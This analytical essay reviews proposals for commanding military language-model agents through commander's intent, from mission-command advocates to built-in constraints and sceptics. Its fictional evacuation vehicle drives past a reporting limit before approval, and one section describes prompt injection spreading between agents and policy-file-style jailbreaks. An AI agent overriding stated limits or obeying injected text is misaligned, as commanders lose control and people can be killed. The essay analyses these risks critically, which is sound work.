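# Mission command and commander's intent for language-model agents in military operations

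## The case for commanding agents as subordinates

Some officers and scholars think the armed forces can direct language-model agents the way they already direct people, through command. A language-model agent is a language model joined to tools, memory and a planning loop, so that it can work through many steps without a person prompting each one. Under mission command, a superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. The superior does this mainly through the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, broad method and desired end state, which subordinates fall back on when their orders no longer fit the situation. Proponents argue that if an agent can act on such a statement, it belongs under a commander in roughly the way a junior officer does, with one identifiable person in charge of everything that it and the agents working with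 it do.

### Nichols's proposal

Major Cody Nichols (2026) makes this case most bluntly in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer writing in a personal capacity, objects to the Pentagon's slogan urging staff to "use" AI because, he argues, "use" is a word for tools and the department wins by commanding forces. He defines an agent as a model with tools, memory and planning loops around it, and an "agentic warfighting unit" as agents under a human commander, with a mission and an intent.

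A commander of agents should know what each one can do, much as an officer knows which teams hold which certifications. Nichols would use task-by-task results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a qualification record. He prefers these to METR's headline figure, which estimates the length of task that models can finish half the time, because results vary so much between tasks. He would add tests suited to the mission, such as the Cybench benchmark for offensive cyber work, and then write an intent that stays within what the agents have shown they can do. His final test, taken from a 2012 paper on mission command by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is whether subordinates carry out the intent after they lose contact with headquarters, and a commander comes to trust agents by watching them do so.

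Nichols argues that an agent can be a subordinate, citing a national security memorandum of June 2026 that ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that such systems "respect the chain of command". He reasons that respect requires the discretion to follow a rule or break it, which no tool has. One verb in a memorandum is weak support for that conclusion. His better argument does not depend on what agents are. The Army classes its mine-detection dogs as tools, yet it assigns dog teams missions and tracks their readiness. If commanders can usefully do the same with agents, they don't need to settle first whether agents are tools or subordinates.

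Nichols's evidence that agents can take in an intent comes from what he calls a task force, which he has run in his basement in Maryland since 2023. It now has dozens of agents running on six graphics cards and a stack of Mac minis. Their mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers can hoard it for sale to China, and they work day and night, including when he is out of reach. He says that he failed at conveying his intent, refined it and eventually learned how. He also says, "I won't pretend a basement translates to a fight." Nobody audits him, and when his agents fail he loses his own money, whereas a failure in the department could kill people.

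Buying cheap graphics cards probably differs from a military operation in more than the stakes. Success in buying them is easy to measure, and a bad purchase shows up quickly. The purpose of a military operation often has no such measure, and an enemy tries to mislead whoever pursues it. Nichols also doesn't report how often his agents misread him or what they did when that happened. His experiment is a reason to run a proper trial, but it supports little beyond that.

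Nichols proposes a trial in which half a dozen officers who understand both agents and mission command would each get an agentic unit for a year, with real missions and ten people. The ten would be a commander, a deputy, a mission commander, a technical certifying officer, a lawyer who settles authorities and boundaries before missions begin, and five noncommissioned officers who turn intent into standards and carry out the mission. Agents would do everything else. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and then move on to other missions, but none involving kinetic force. Each unit would record its model versions, mission orders, agent taskings and human interventions, and the department would judge how it handled communications failures and costs. Nichols also wants the department to count its agents as it counts other forces, including how many further agents they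 spawn and how many taskings no human wrote.

That last point bears on fragmented judgment, in which someone or something judges each part of a task but nobody judges the whole. Once agents create and task other agents, the commander no longer sees every order that follows from the original intent. Nichols accepts this and concludes that the commander must still answer for the outcome, since an agent has no career to end. He also concedes that, unlike human subordinates, a thousand agents may run on the same weights, the learned numbers that produce a model's behaviour, and so can all fail in the same way at once. Part of his remedy is to look for flaws in the agents during operations the force can tolerate losing. He reasons that finding a flaw in one copy reveals it in all of them.

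The US government is moving towards some command structure for autonomous systems, though it is focusing more on vehicles than on software. Nichols cites a draft Senate bill, which the Armed Services Committee advanced by 18 votes to nine, that could establish a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. After Nichols wrote, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum, dated 30 September 2026, directing the department to prepare a path to an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command is still only a concept, and only the Senate committee has backed the provision in the bill. The Senate's version also leaves out autonomous cyber operations, where Nichols would begin.

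### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and two colleagues in Australia (2026) reach a similar position, starting from the long debate over autonomous weapons. Much of that debate has been about "meaningful human control", which they take to mean that an operator directly supervises a system and can intervene in what it does. For the control to be meaningful, the operator needs training, enough information, a working means of intervention and enough time to use it. They think this standard breaks down in war, for reasons that have little to do with how capable the machine is.

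Direct control depends on a continuous and often high-bandwidth link, which an adversary can jam or degrade. Each channel that lets the operator watch and intervene also gives the adversary another point to attack. Direct control also slows the system down. Armed forces buy autonomous systems largely to sense, decide and act faster than an opponent, and they lose that advantage if the system must wait for a person at each step. Hepworth and colleagues see something close to a paradox in developing autonomy and then restricting it until a human can supervise every step. They add that armies do not run their human units this way either. A brigade commander is responsible for a platoon through the chain of command, without watching it continuously.

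These points make a good case that constant supervision will sometimes be impossible or very expensive. They don't show that a machine will act well without it, and a force that doubts it will can instead keep the machine away from places where the link may fail.

Hepworth and colleagues propose instead that a human commander delegate authority to the machine through an intent, and that the machine act on its own within bounds the force has tested and certified beforehand. They call this meaningful human command. The term comes from a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, which suggested that commanders sign advance directives for autonomous systems, modelled on the directives patients leave about their medical care. The newer version is based on mission command and also allows machines to delegate. Once a machine has received its part of the mission in a form it can process, it may divide that part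 into pieces and assign them to other machines. The commander still decides what the mission is and why it is needed, while the machines determine among themselves how to carry it out.

### The evacuation vehicle

Hepworth and colleagues explain the idea through a fictional story about an uncrewed ground vehicle. The story is the fullest account that supporters of this view have given of an agent acting on intent.

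A loitering munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier nearby unconscious and needing urgent surgery. Headquarters refuses an air evacuation because of surface-to-air threats, and carrying the casualty out by hand would take more soldiers from the fight. The commander gives the unit's uncrewed vehicle a spoken order in ordinary language that covers the priorities of the evacuation, the main control measures and the end state, which is the casualty in surgical care.

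The vehicle returns three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy could easily spot the vehicle and might direct more fire at the rest of the unit. Another runs off-road under partial tree cover, with a moderate risk of detection and a fair chance of debris on the track. The last is well hidden but steep, narrow and slow, and might exhaust the vehicle's energy. For each route, the commander sees estimates of travel time, exposure, energy use and the probability of a breakdown.

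The commander picks the covered off-road route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If exposure rises above nominal limits, the vehicle must report at once. If a detour from the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend a course. Such a condition is a delegation limit, a stated bound beyond which a subordinate must report back before acting. The vehicle then gives a back-brief, repeating the mission, the route and the main constraints so that the commander can catch any misunderstanding before the vehicle sets off.

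The trail is drier than expected, and the vehicle raises dust. It slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to travel time. That is within its limit, so it acts alone and sends a short message, and the commander concurs. Further on, a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%, so the vehicle has to consult the commander. It reports the detour, the added mechanical risk and the casualty's stable condition, but is warned almost immediately that the message has not got through. It sends a second message saying that it has entered a communications dead zone and is going ahead. Partway through the detour, the detour report reaches the commander, who approves. The soldier arrives at the field hospital.

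Hepworth and colleagues argue that a good human subordinate would also have weighed the limit against the purpose behind it and taken the detour. They have a point, since a vehicle that obeyed the 5% rule to the letter and waited for permission would have sat in front of a fallen tree with a dying soldier aboard. No list of permitted actions is likely to cover every obstacle, and the story shows how a stated purpose helps with those it misses.

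But the vehicle's good judgment is written into the plot. The reader knows the detour was right because the commander approves it and the soldier survives. Suppose the commander had set the limit for an unstated reason, such as friendly artillery being due to fire on the neighbouring track. Given the same words, the vehicle would have driven into the barrage, and its reasoning would have looked just as sound to it. Because the story contains no case in which going past the limit is a mistake, it cannot show whether the vehicle understood its commander or overrode an order and was lucky.

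Even the order is ambiguous. It requires the vehicle to notify the commander of a long deviation and make a recommendation, but doesn't specify whether the vehicle must wait for an answer. Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as unapproved until the reply arrives, which implies waiting, but a literal reader could conclude that sending the message is enough. It is also unclear whether the 5% threshold applies to each change or to their sum. The slowdown and the detour together could add 9 or 10%, and if the threshold applies to each change, a vehicle that made a series of 3% adjustments might never have to report. A human lieutenant would probably ask or guess sensibly, but for a machine someone has to settle these questions, and the back-brief in the story does not cover them.

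The approval comes too late to affect the decision. The vehicle is already acting on it, and a refusal would have meant turning round with the casualty. This is fairly normal under mission command, but it means that at the hardest moment of the story the human contributes only what they said before departure, and the outcome depends on how the machine interprets it.

Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the vehicle's capabilities are fictional, and they stipulate that the unit trained, evaluated and certified it in the months before the operation. They grant that the commander can trust the vehicle but the vehicle does not trust the commander. They also report that research on shared understanding between people and robots has measured only the human side, while machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". In a 2020 assessment for the Association of the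 United States Army, R. J. Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether machines could meet the principles of shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative (acting beyond specific orders while staying within the intent). Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless change all four answers to yes, with qualifications on understanding and initiative. They cite recent advances in AI and their review of the literature, but much of the explanation for each change is that the vehicle in the story managed it, which is weak support.

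They also describe a hazard of the word "subordinate". In their hypothetical example, a supply vehicle keeps close to the platoon sergeant, and the soldiers decide that it has bonded with him like a military working dog. The actual cause is a quirk in its reward function that makes it favour familiar data when choosing which beacon to follow. The habit is harmless here, but soldiers who mistake a quirk for loyalty may also mistake one for judgment. A commander who thinks of an agent as a promising lieutenant is more likely to make that error than one who thinks of it as equipment. Hepworth and colleagues would nonetheless give robots the equivalent of a rank to show what they are fit for, whereas Nichols warns against rushing to make a robot a corporal.

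The hardware, at least, is no longer far-fetched. John (2026) reports in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* that the US Army chose six vendors in August 2026 for prototype autonomous resupply vehicles that can also evacuate casualties. Trials would be needed to establish whether such a vehicle could handle the fallen tree and the dead radio as its fictional counterpart does.

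### What the Pentagon has asked for

There is well-funded official demand for something like this. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, named seven priority projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop and experiment with AI agents for battle management and decision support. Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) quotes the strategy's aim of using agents for tasks ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

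A few days later, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, launched a contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. It offers up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that sits between a commander and a fleet of uncrewed vehicles. According to *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the orchestrator would translate a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into machine execution. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group at the time, wanted people to command machines as they already command one another, through "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", rather than by clicking through menus. The contest aims to let any servicemember give the orders, not only specially trained pilots,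 according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026).

Davidovic thinks that language-model agents are the obvious way to meet this requirement, and perhaps the only one. It is less certain how much of mission command the Pentagon is buying. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) reports that the sample order given to competitors was "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" (a USV is an uncrewed surface vessel). The order is in plain language, but it includes no reason for the move, so a boat that met an obstacle would have no intent to reason from. Donovan's list of effects, constraints, timing and priorities comes closer to including intent, but it doesn't explicitly include the purpose behind the effects, which a subordinate relies on when the plan fails.

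Defence officials told the reporter that generative AI should translate commands and should not control how drones behave. Two of OpenAI's partners built its open-source model into their bids, and a company spokesperson said that OpenAI's own involvement would be cursory. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's software would translate voice commands but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or choose targets. Yet the Los Angeles Times notes that a diagram in one entry places OpenAI's software in a box labelled "Orchestrator", between the human operator and the machines. Translation is easy to separate from control when the order is to move five kilometres east, but when a commander says what effect to achieve and the software has to work out which boats go where, translating the order includes choosing a method.

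Few results are available. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a six-month contest in five phases, which starts with software, moves to real-world tests and later includes target acquisition and engagement. Companies that fail a round drop out. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that in November 2026, ten months after the launch, the department announced that the programme had "advanced" and said it would publish results when the challenge ends. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators ran each entry through live tests and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could bring different kinds of vehicle together. These are sensible criteria, but neither account mentions a test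 of what the software does when the link fails and the order no longer fits the situation. Nichols puts that test last, and the fictional vehicle passes it.

### Whether AI pulls decisions upward

The November announcement promotes putting one operator in charge of a mixed fleet across several domains. Advocates of mission command may see this as delegation, since the vehicles do more on their own, but it can equally mean that one person now makes decisions that several crews and their officers used to make.

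Many officers expect the second outcome. Air University's *Mission Command*, a collection of summaries of officers' research papers, includes several versions of this concern. Captain Stephanie Albanese argued in 2025 that AI will show every level of command the same picture at the same moment, so a general will be able to decide as quickly as the lieutenant on the spot and will be tempted to do so for speed. Major Salvatore Corrado wrote the same year that when a tactical commander uses some initiative and departs slightly from what superiors expected, they see it on their data feeds and step in, and after enough of this the commander stops making decisions. Captain Esther Yoon argued in 2021 that networks tying every platform to a central operations centre spread responsibility across a large staff and make individuals unwilling to take risks.

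Others in the collection expect AI to help the lower levels. Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald argued in 2025 that a common picture lets subordinate commanders act independently without losing sight of one another. Captain Elizabeth McLamb wrote in 2020 that software able to generate and compare thousands of courses of action would let junior battle managers seize an advantage sooner, provided that senior commanders explicitly delegated authority and resisted the temptation to use the network to centralise control. The Air University summaries give these as arguments, not measurements. Both sides agree that the same equipment can serve either style of command, depending on how senior officers choose to use it.

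Nichols shares the worry and calls centralisation a recurring pitfall when technology advances quickly. He attributes it to where the model runs. If a unit's agents depend on a vendor's servers or a distant data centre, which he calls "remote cognition", the enemy can cut the connection, and a contract dispute can end the service before any fighting starts. The agents also answer to both the unit and the vendor. He would therefore run smaller open-weight models on hardware that the unit carries, accept some loss of performance, and let the agents continue within their intent when the connection fails. He says China is instead moving towards centralisation and testing whether AI can replace commanders whom its leader no longer trusts.

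This is a good answer to the problem of cut links, but a much weaker one to Corrado's problem, which is that senior officers interfere when the link works. A local model does nothing to stop a general who can see the feed from bypassing the unit's commander, and the detailed records that Nichols wants each unit to keep would give that general more to look at if they were sent up the chain live. Nichols's pilot units also have only ten people, so much of the initiative at the bottom would belong to software. Because software cannot complain about interference or resign over it, one of the ordinary checks on micromanagement would weaken. The pilot units could at least measure the problem. Nichols already wants them to log every human intervention, and noting which ones came from above the unit's commander would show how often headquarters interfered.

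## The case for building intent into the software as limits and priorities

When a commander states the intent in speech, the machine has to work out what the commander meant, as the evacuation vehicle did with its 5% limit. Some writers want officers and engineers to settle such questions before the operation starts, by turning the intent into limits that the software cannot cross and priorities that it must weigh. They care more about predictable behaviour and less about initiative than the proponents of command do.

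### Synthesized Command and Control

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an article for Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University think the usual safeguard, requiring human approval before a machine uses lethal force, comes too late. By the time a system requests approval for a strike, its algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, and the person can only accept or refuse the options that remain. If the software has moved every drone to the east of a town, for instance, the commander can veto an eastern strike but may have no time to order a western one. Requiring approval for every earlier step would solve this but bring back the delays of direct supervision. This is a good reason not to rely on final approval alone, though not a reason to abolish it.

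Annett and Giordano would instead put the commander's choices into the software, as constraints and weights that apply to everything it does. They call this Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. It separates the elements of an agent's behaviour that change slowly, including the commander's intent, policy and long-term objectives, from fast responses to local conditions, such as a new threat or an unexpected opening. A weighting function sets how much each element affects the agent's actions, based on the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and current conditions.

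They express the idea in signal-processing notation. A(f) is the agent's activity at each frequency f, where a low frequency means slow change. Applying the weight W(f) to A(f) gives S(f), the resulting behaviour. The natural reading is multiplication, S(f) = W(f) × A(f), which is how a graphic equaliser on a stereo keeps the bass loud while turning down the treble.

The formula does little more than preserve the slow elements and let the fast ones grow or shrink with context. An engineer could not build the system from the article's description. It does not define how to measure an agent's activity, assign a frequency to a decision, or turn a sentence of intent into a value of W. It also uses its terms inconsistently. S(f) is the system's actual behaviour in the body of the article but the supervisory constraints in the caption to its diagram, and frequency changes from a property of the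 behaviour to a property of the conditions around it.

Speed is also an odd basis for sorting behaviour. Braking for a child who runs into the road and firing at a sudden movement are both fast responses, and a weight that depended only on frequency would strengthen or weaken them together. Annett and Giordano want W to respond to context, but its effect would then depend almost entirely on the rules for interpreting context, which they have not set out. They are now adding fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so that control can shift between human and machine by degrees. Their May 2026 article contains no test or worked example, and they do not appear to have published one since.

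The proposal is clearer about what it is meant to prevent. An AI system that does something nobody programmed or expected can exceed its commander's intent, which Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, call "insubordination by algorithm". Nichols, or Hepworth and colleagues, might see initiative in some behaviour that Annett and Giordano could treat as a malfunction, such as a vehicle driving on past its reporting limit.

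### Advance control directives

Devitt's 2023 paper, the source of the term "meaningful human command", is more specific about who would write the limits and how. She proposes advance control directives, modelled on the medical directives that patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding. Advance control directives would cover autonomous systems that nobody can supervise after deployment. A system might act too fast, as in cyber defence, or belong to a swarm too large to follow. A surveillance vessel might do so little for so long that its operators stop paying attention.

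The commander would first work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down fast systems until they could examine each decision, and speed up slow ones to stay alert. The directive would then set out what the machine can do, its weak points, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. Once out of contact, the machine would compare its situation with the directive's scenarios, take the actions the directive authorises and keep a record for the commander. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

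This looks more like detailed command, in which the superior also prescribes how to do the task, than like mission command. Devitt accepts that orders to people leave room for interpretation, while orders to machines would list many more options and authorise a path through them. Yet she cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British, and concludes that autonomous systems need to be agile too. It is hard to see how they could be if, as she expects, they are incapable of deviating from what the directive authorises. A directive could authorise a very wide range of actions, but the commander would then have decided less in advance.

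The medical precedent is not encouraging either. Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and doctors and patients find it very hard to discuss the possibilities in enough depth beforehand. She tells armed forces to take this seriously, but hopes they can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for. A relative or doctor can interpret a medical directive when it doesn't quite fit, but Devitt's directive would guide the machine itself, so armed forces would lack that safeguard. She proposes a method but reports no trial of it.

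### Turning a stated strategy into goals and constraints

Both proposals need someone to translate what a commander wants into terms software can process. In *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023) trained a model to do this using the board game Risk, in which players place troops on a map and fight for territory. This early work used models that are now far out of date, but it tested the translation directly.

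The researchers recruited 230 people online and collected 1,053 examples. For each one, a player saw where two opponents had placed their troops and then placed 14 of their own. The player rated six goals, such as fighting as many battles as possible, from −100 to 100. The player then chose up to eight constraints, such as having troops on a particular continent, and described the strategy in ordinary language. The model had 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It read the description and the troop placements, put each goal into one of five bands, and picked constraints from 190 possibilities.

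On 30 examples held back from training, the model got an average of 2.76 of the six goals and 5.53 of the eight constraints right. People given the same task after a short tutorial got 1.87 and 4.28, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 2.10 and 3.80. Tambwekar and colleagues stress that their model beat both, but it still got more than half the goals wrong. Guessing at random among five bands would get 1.2 goals right, so the human readers did only slightly better than chance. The task was hard partly because players used the scale differently, so one player's 60 may have been another's 90.

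The real task would probably be harder. The players wrote their descriptions after filling in the goals and constraints, which may have brought their wording closer to the answers. The researchers also never had software play the game from the translation. But the human readers did not know the writers, and officers who had trained together might have understood one another better.

*Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) is a later paper by some of the same researchers, who used the same strategies to test newer models, including GPT-5.2. Their system turns a strategy into pairs, each with a reason and a checkable rule such as "Place 5 troops on Territory A". A search program then discards moves that break the rule before exploring them. With all six models, this system placed the troops closer to where the player had put them than any other method did, though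 the gain was sometimes small. GPT-5.2's distance score, where lower is better, was 0.54 with the system and 0.58 when the researchers simply asked it for a placement.

One of their comparisons modestly supports the complaint that final approval comes too late. On 100 examples, applying the rules during the search gave a distance of 0.75. Filtering candidates only after the model had generated them gave 0.86 and took longer, because many had broken a rule early on. The filter was a program and the setting was a board game, so this is only an analogy for a person approving a strike.

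In one of the system's errors, a player had called red "the central part of the map" and the place to go, and the system put all 14 troops on two red territories. The player had spread them over seven territories on four continents, with only two troops on red. Alrashedy and colleagues class this as an overly restrictive constraint, but a human reader could easily have made the same mistake. They inspected 100 examples by hand and traced most errors to ambiguous descriptions or to goals that the player had not fully stated.

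Translation seems to work better on narrower requests. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026), six models converted video-game testers' goals into a formal planning language, and each got more than 92% right. Some engineers now use the language model only for this step. In the drone swarm described in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026), a small model turns the operator's words into constraints and target names, and conventional planning algorithms do the rest. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a planner for spacecraft rendezvous, keeps preferences separate from hard constraints and instructs the model to extract only stated intent and leave the rest blank.

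Leaving blanks is safer than inventing an intent, but it doesn't supply what the commander left out. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a planning system that would extract the higher commander's intent from the written operation order. It defines the further tasks needed to achieve that intent as ones the unit's own commander identifies by judgment. *IFPV* (2026) gives more of this work to software. Several agents break an intent into actions and check hard constraints before execution. In simulation, this improved mission success by 19.4% over a language model planning in a single step, but that result is for the whole system and doesn't show how much the constraints contributed.

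Limits can also conflict. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) describes a design for mobile phone networks in which an agent revises the requirements when it can't meet them all. For one comparison, Alrashedy and colleagues built a program that keeps the largest set of constraints that some plan can satisfy. In a military system, that rule could drop a limit on civilian harm to keep two limits on fuel. A commander who states intent as limits therefore also has to rank them.

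### A calculation at a bridge

Alrashedy and colleagues score a troop placement with a formula that combines priorities and limits. They multiply how well the placement meets each goal by that goal's weight, add up the results, and subtract a penalty for each limit it violates. The penalty is so large that meeting the goals can never offset it.

Suppose a commander must delay an enemy column at a river while civilians are fleeing across the only bridge. The commander could destroy the bridge or block the approach on the far bank, which leaves a way through on foot. The numbers below are invented, and 1 is the best possible result.

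| Plan | Delay to the enemy | Civilian passage | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the bridge | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Block the far approach | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The software destroys the bridge if delay has a weight of 0.7, and blocks the approach if the weights are equal. If w is the weight on delay, destroying the bridge scores w and blocking the approach scores 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w), and the two are equal when w is two thirds. The software therefore destroys the bridge only if delay counts for more than twice as much as civilian passage. A commander can decide before the operation whether delay matters that much, a lawyer can challenge the decision, and an investigator can look it up afterwards. An order to delay the enemy "while minimising harm to civilians" would leave the same trade-off to whoever interpreted it.

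The result depends on the estimates, however. If blocking the approach would achieve a delay of 0.7 instead of 0.6, it scores higher than destroying the bridge, 0.73 to 0.70, even with the heavier weight on delay. A commander who would never cut off the civilians should enter their passage as a limit instead of relying on weights, because a limit rules out destroying the bridge whatever the other numbers are.

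More seriously, the method cannot weigh a consideration that nobody entered. Suppose the bridge also carries the water main to a hospital, or the commander's own division will need it for a counterattack in two days. The software would still report 0.70 against 0.66, because neither fact changes the numbers in the table. The weights also omit the reason for delaying the enemy. If the commander wanted time for a neighbouring unit to withdraw, and that unit has already got away, the delay may no longer be worth anything, but the software would still give it a weight of 0.7. A subordinate who knew the purpose could recognise that the delay was no longer needed.

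Defenders of built-in limits can reply that people forget things too, and that stated limits can at least be tested before use. Devitt's rehearsals are meant to do this. A team could run the bridge mission thousands of times in simulation, pick out the runs in which the software did something the commander would reject, and add whatever was missing. Devitt points to a tool for an existing wargame simulator that feeds false sensor readings and delayed messages into a scenario, so a team could also learn how the software behaves when its information is wrong or late. Testers can check automatically whether software crossed a numerical limit, but someone has to judge each run to check whether an agent honoured a spoken intent.

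This reply is strong when the limits are few and the surroundings are well understood, as with a torpedo and a ship. It is weaker at the bridge, because a simulation that leaves out the water main will not reveal the omission unless a person watching happens to think of it. The force could tell the machine to stop whenever conditions differ from those in the rehearsals, but the machine would have to detect the difference. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck when it is pointed at cardboard wheels, and she notes that getting AI to detect when it has become unreliable may be intractable.

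## The case that agents lack the understanding on which intent relies

A thoughtful officer at the bridge might ask about the hospital's water even if no order mentioned it. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, published by the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone (2026) doubts that an army can count on a language-model agent to fill such gaps. He attributes the problem to ordinary language, which is ambiguous and leaves much unsaid. He expects the models to improve, but people will still be using that language to instruct them. He therefore argues that the army should keep agents away from any task where a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. His evidence on agents runs only to about the middle of 2025, when he could still call most writing about them speculative.

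### Language, orders and code

Freestone starts from animal signals. He defines communication as a sender's attempt to command a receiver, and command as controlling another's behaviour without direct force. Bees tell their sisters honestly where the pollen is because they share an interest, while a threatened cat arches its back to look bigger than it is. People talk to both allies and rivals, so he expects human language to serve honesty and deceit, and to stay partly ambiguous. The definition is broad enough to count gossip as deferred command, but little of his later argument depends on it.

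His argument relies more on comparing four forms of communication by how complex the commands can be, how ambiguous they are and how much context the receiver has to supply.

| Form of communication | Complexity | Ambiguity | Context the receiver must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal signals | Low | Usually high | None |
| Ordinary language | High | Varies, but never absent | A great deal |
| Military orders | High | Lower, through conventions and shared interests | Less than in conversation, more than in code |
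| Programming languages | High | Minimal | None |

He borrows an example from the linguist Steven Pinker. A person who is told that Ralph is an elephant, that elephants live in Africa and that elephants have tusks infers that Ralph lives in the same Africa as other elephants but has his own tusks. The words don't establish either point, so a programmer would have to specify both.

Armed forces reduce ambiguity in orders by using standard vocabulary, making radio operators read messages back, and writing orders under fixed headings such as situation, mission and execution. Orders still omit a lot, because soldiers who share a language, a training system and an institution can fill in the rest.

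Part of what they supply is implicit intent, the things a commander wants but doesn't say. Freestone takes the idea from *How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues, 2025), which studies planning software that would test courses of action in a simulated war game. Its example is avoiding casualties, which a commander wants on almost every mission and may never mention. People with different educations or cultures may bring different implicit intents to the same order, with bad results. Freestone concludes that neither a machine nor a person can extract these intents from the words of the order alone, and that the receiver must already know them or find them in the context.

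This is true almost by definition, and it applies as much to a lieutenant on her first day as to an agent. It also shifts the question from the language to the receiver. If the problem is that the receiver doesn't know enough, then what a particular agent knows matters a great deal, and the claim that language won't improve does not settle that. Writing everything down, the obvious remedy, would lead back to detailed command.

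Freestone also appeals to history. From the 1960s many programmers hoped that people would be able to program computers in plain English, but for decades nobody managed it. He quotes a 2001 paper by Pane and Myers, who attributed the difficulty to the computer, which "cannot infer from context or enter into a clarification dialog". Language models do both, though not always well, and Freestone notes that some systems now ask clarifying questions. The earlier failure of plain-English programming is therefore weak evidence about language models.

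### Turning an order into something a machine can execute

Before language models, armed forces tried to close the gap by designing battle management languages, which express orders and intent in a standard form that people, simulations and other military systems should all interpret identically. Coalitions need them most, because their members have different languages and military cultures and can't rely on the same implicit intents. Schade and two colleagues published a grammar for such a language in 2011, with freedom from ambiguity as a central requirement. According to Freestone, nobody has yet produced a single language that works between people, between machines, and between people and machines. Even a perfect language would convey only what the commander expressed in it.

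Agents seem to remove the need for such a language, because the commander can speak normally and leave the formalising to software. Freestone thinks that intent can get lost when the software does this. An agent may write a program and run its first attempt, without the trial and error a programmer would normally use to correct it. It may call another program through an application programming interface (API), which accepts requests only in a fixed format. It may operate a computer by clicking and typing, or write to people and other agents in ordinary language, which adds a second round of ambiguity.

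He gives the example of someone who asks an agent for an economy flight to Melbourne "next Wednesday", at around seven. The agent has to work out which Wednesday the person means, how close to seven is close enough, and whether it may guess. A booking site requires a definite date and flight, but it doesn't check that they are the ones the person wanted. The completed form doesn't show that the request was ambiguous.

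The same could happen with an order to a vehicle or a weapon, and the purpose may be lost along with the ambiguity. An interface for moving supply trucks might have fields for the destination and the arrival time but none for the reason. The truck would then receive a detailed order, however well the first agent understood the intent. To preserve the intent, engineers would have to add a field for the purpose or pass along the original order. The truck's software would also have to be able to use that information, and the ambiguity would return if the purpose were written in ordinary language.

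Ordinary language also makes agents easier to deceive. A conventional program keeps its instructions apart from the data it works on, while a language model receives both as text through the same channel. In a prompt injection attack, someone inserts an instruction into that text, for example by placing it on a web page the agent will later read. Researchers have shown that such an instruction can copy itself from one agent to the next. Freestone describes agents as obeying like ordinary software but lacking people's natural defences against lies. He presents the comparison with people as a prediction because he found no research that tests it directly.

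The danger may be greater for an agent that acts on intent. An enemy might be able to stop it without forging an order, just by feeding it a false report that the neighbouring unit had already withdrawn, because an agent that knew the purpose of its task would conclude that the task no longer mattered. But people fall for false reports too, and an agent could believe one even if it understood the intent perfectly, so this weakness is different from a lack of understanding.

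### What the Australian Army should allow

Freestone considers several remedies and finds a drawback in each. An army can force users to enter commands in a rigid format, but this loses much of the convenience of plain speech, and attackers have bypassed models' safeguards with text formatted to look like a policy file. An army can also train a model on military jargon and doctrine, which should help it interpret orders correctly, but the better an agent knows an organisation, the more sensitive data it has to hold. Freestone would limit the data each user can reach through the agent by rank or clearance.

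He regards a back-brief as the minimum safeguard for agents that plan, schedule or analyse data. A back-brief takes time and can't guarantee that the agent will do what it described. But people who keep having to answer an agent's questions learn to give fuller instructions.

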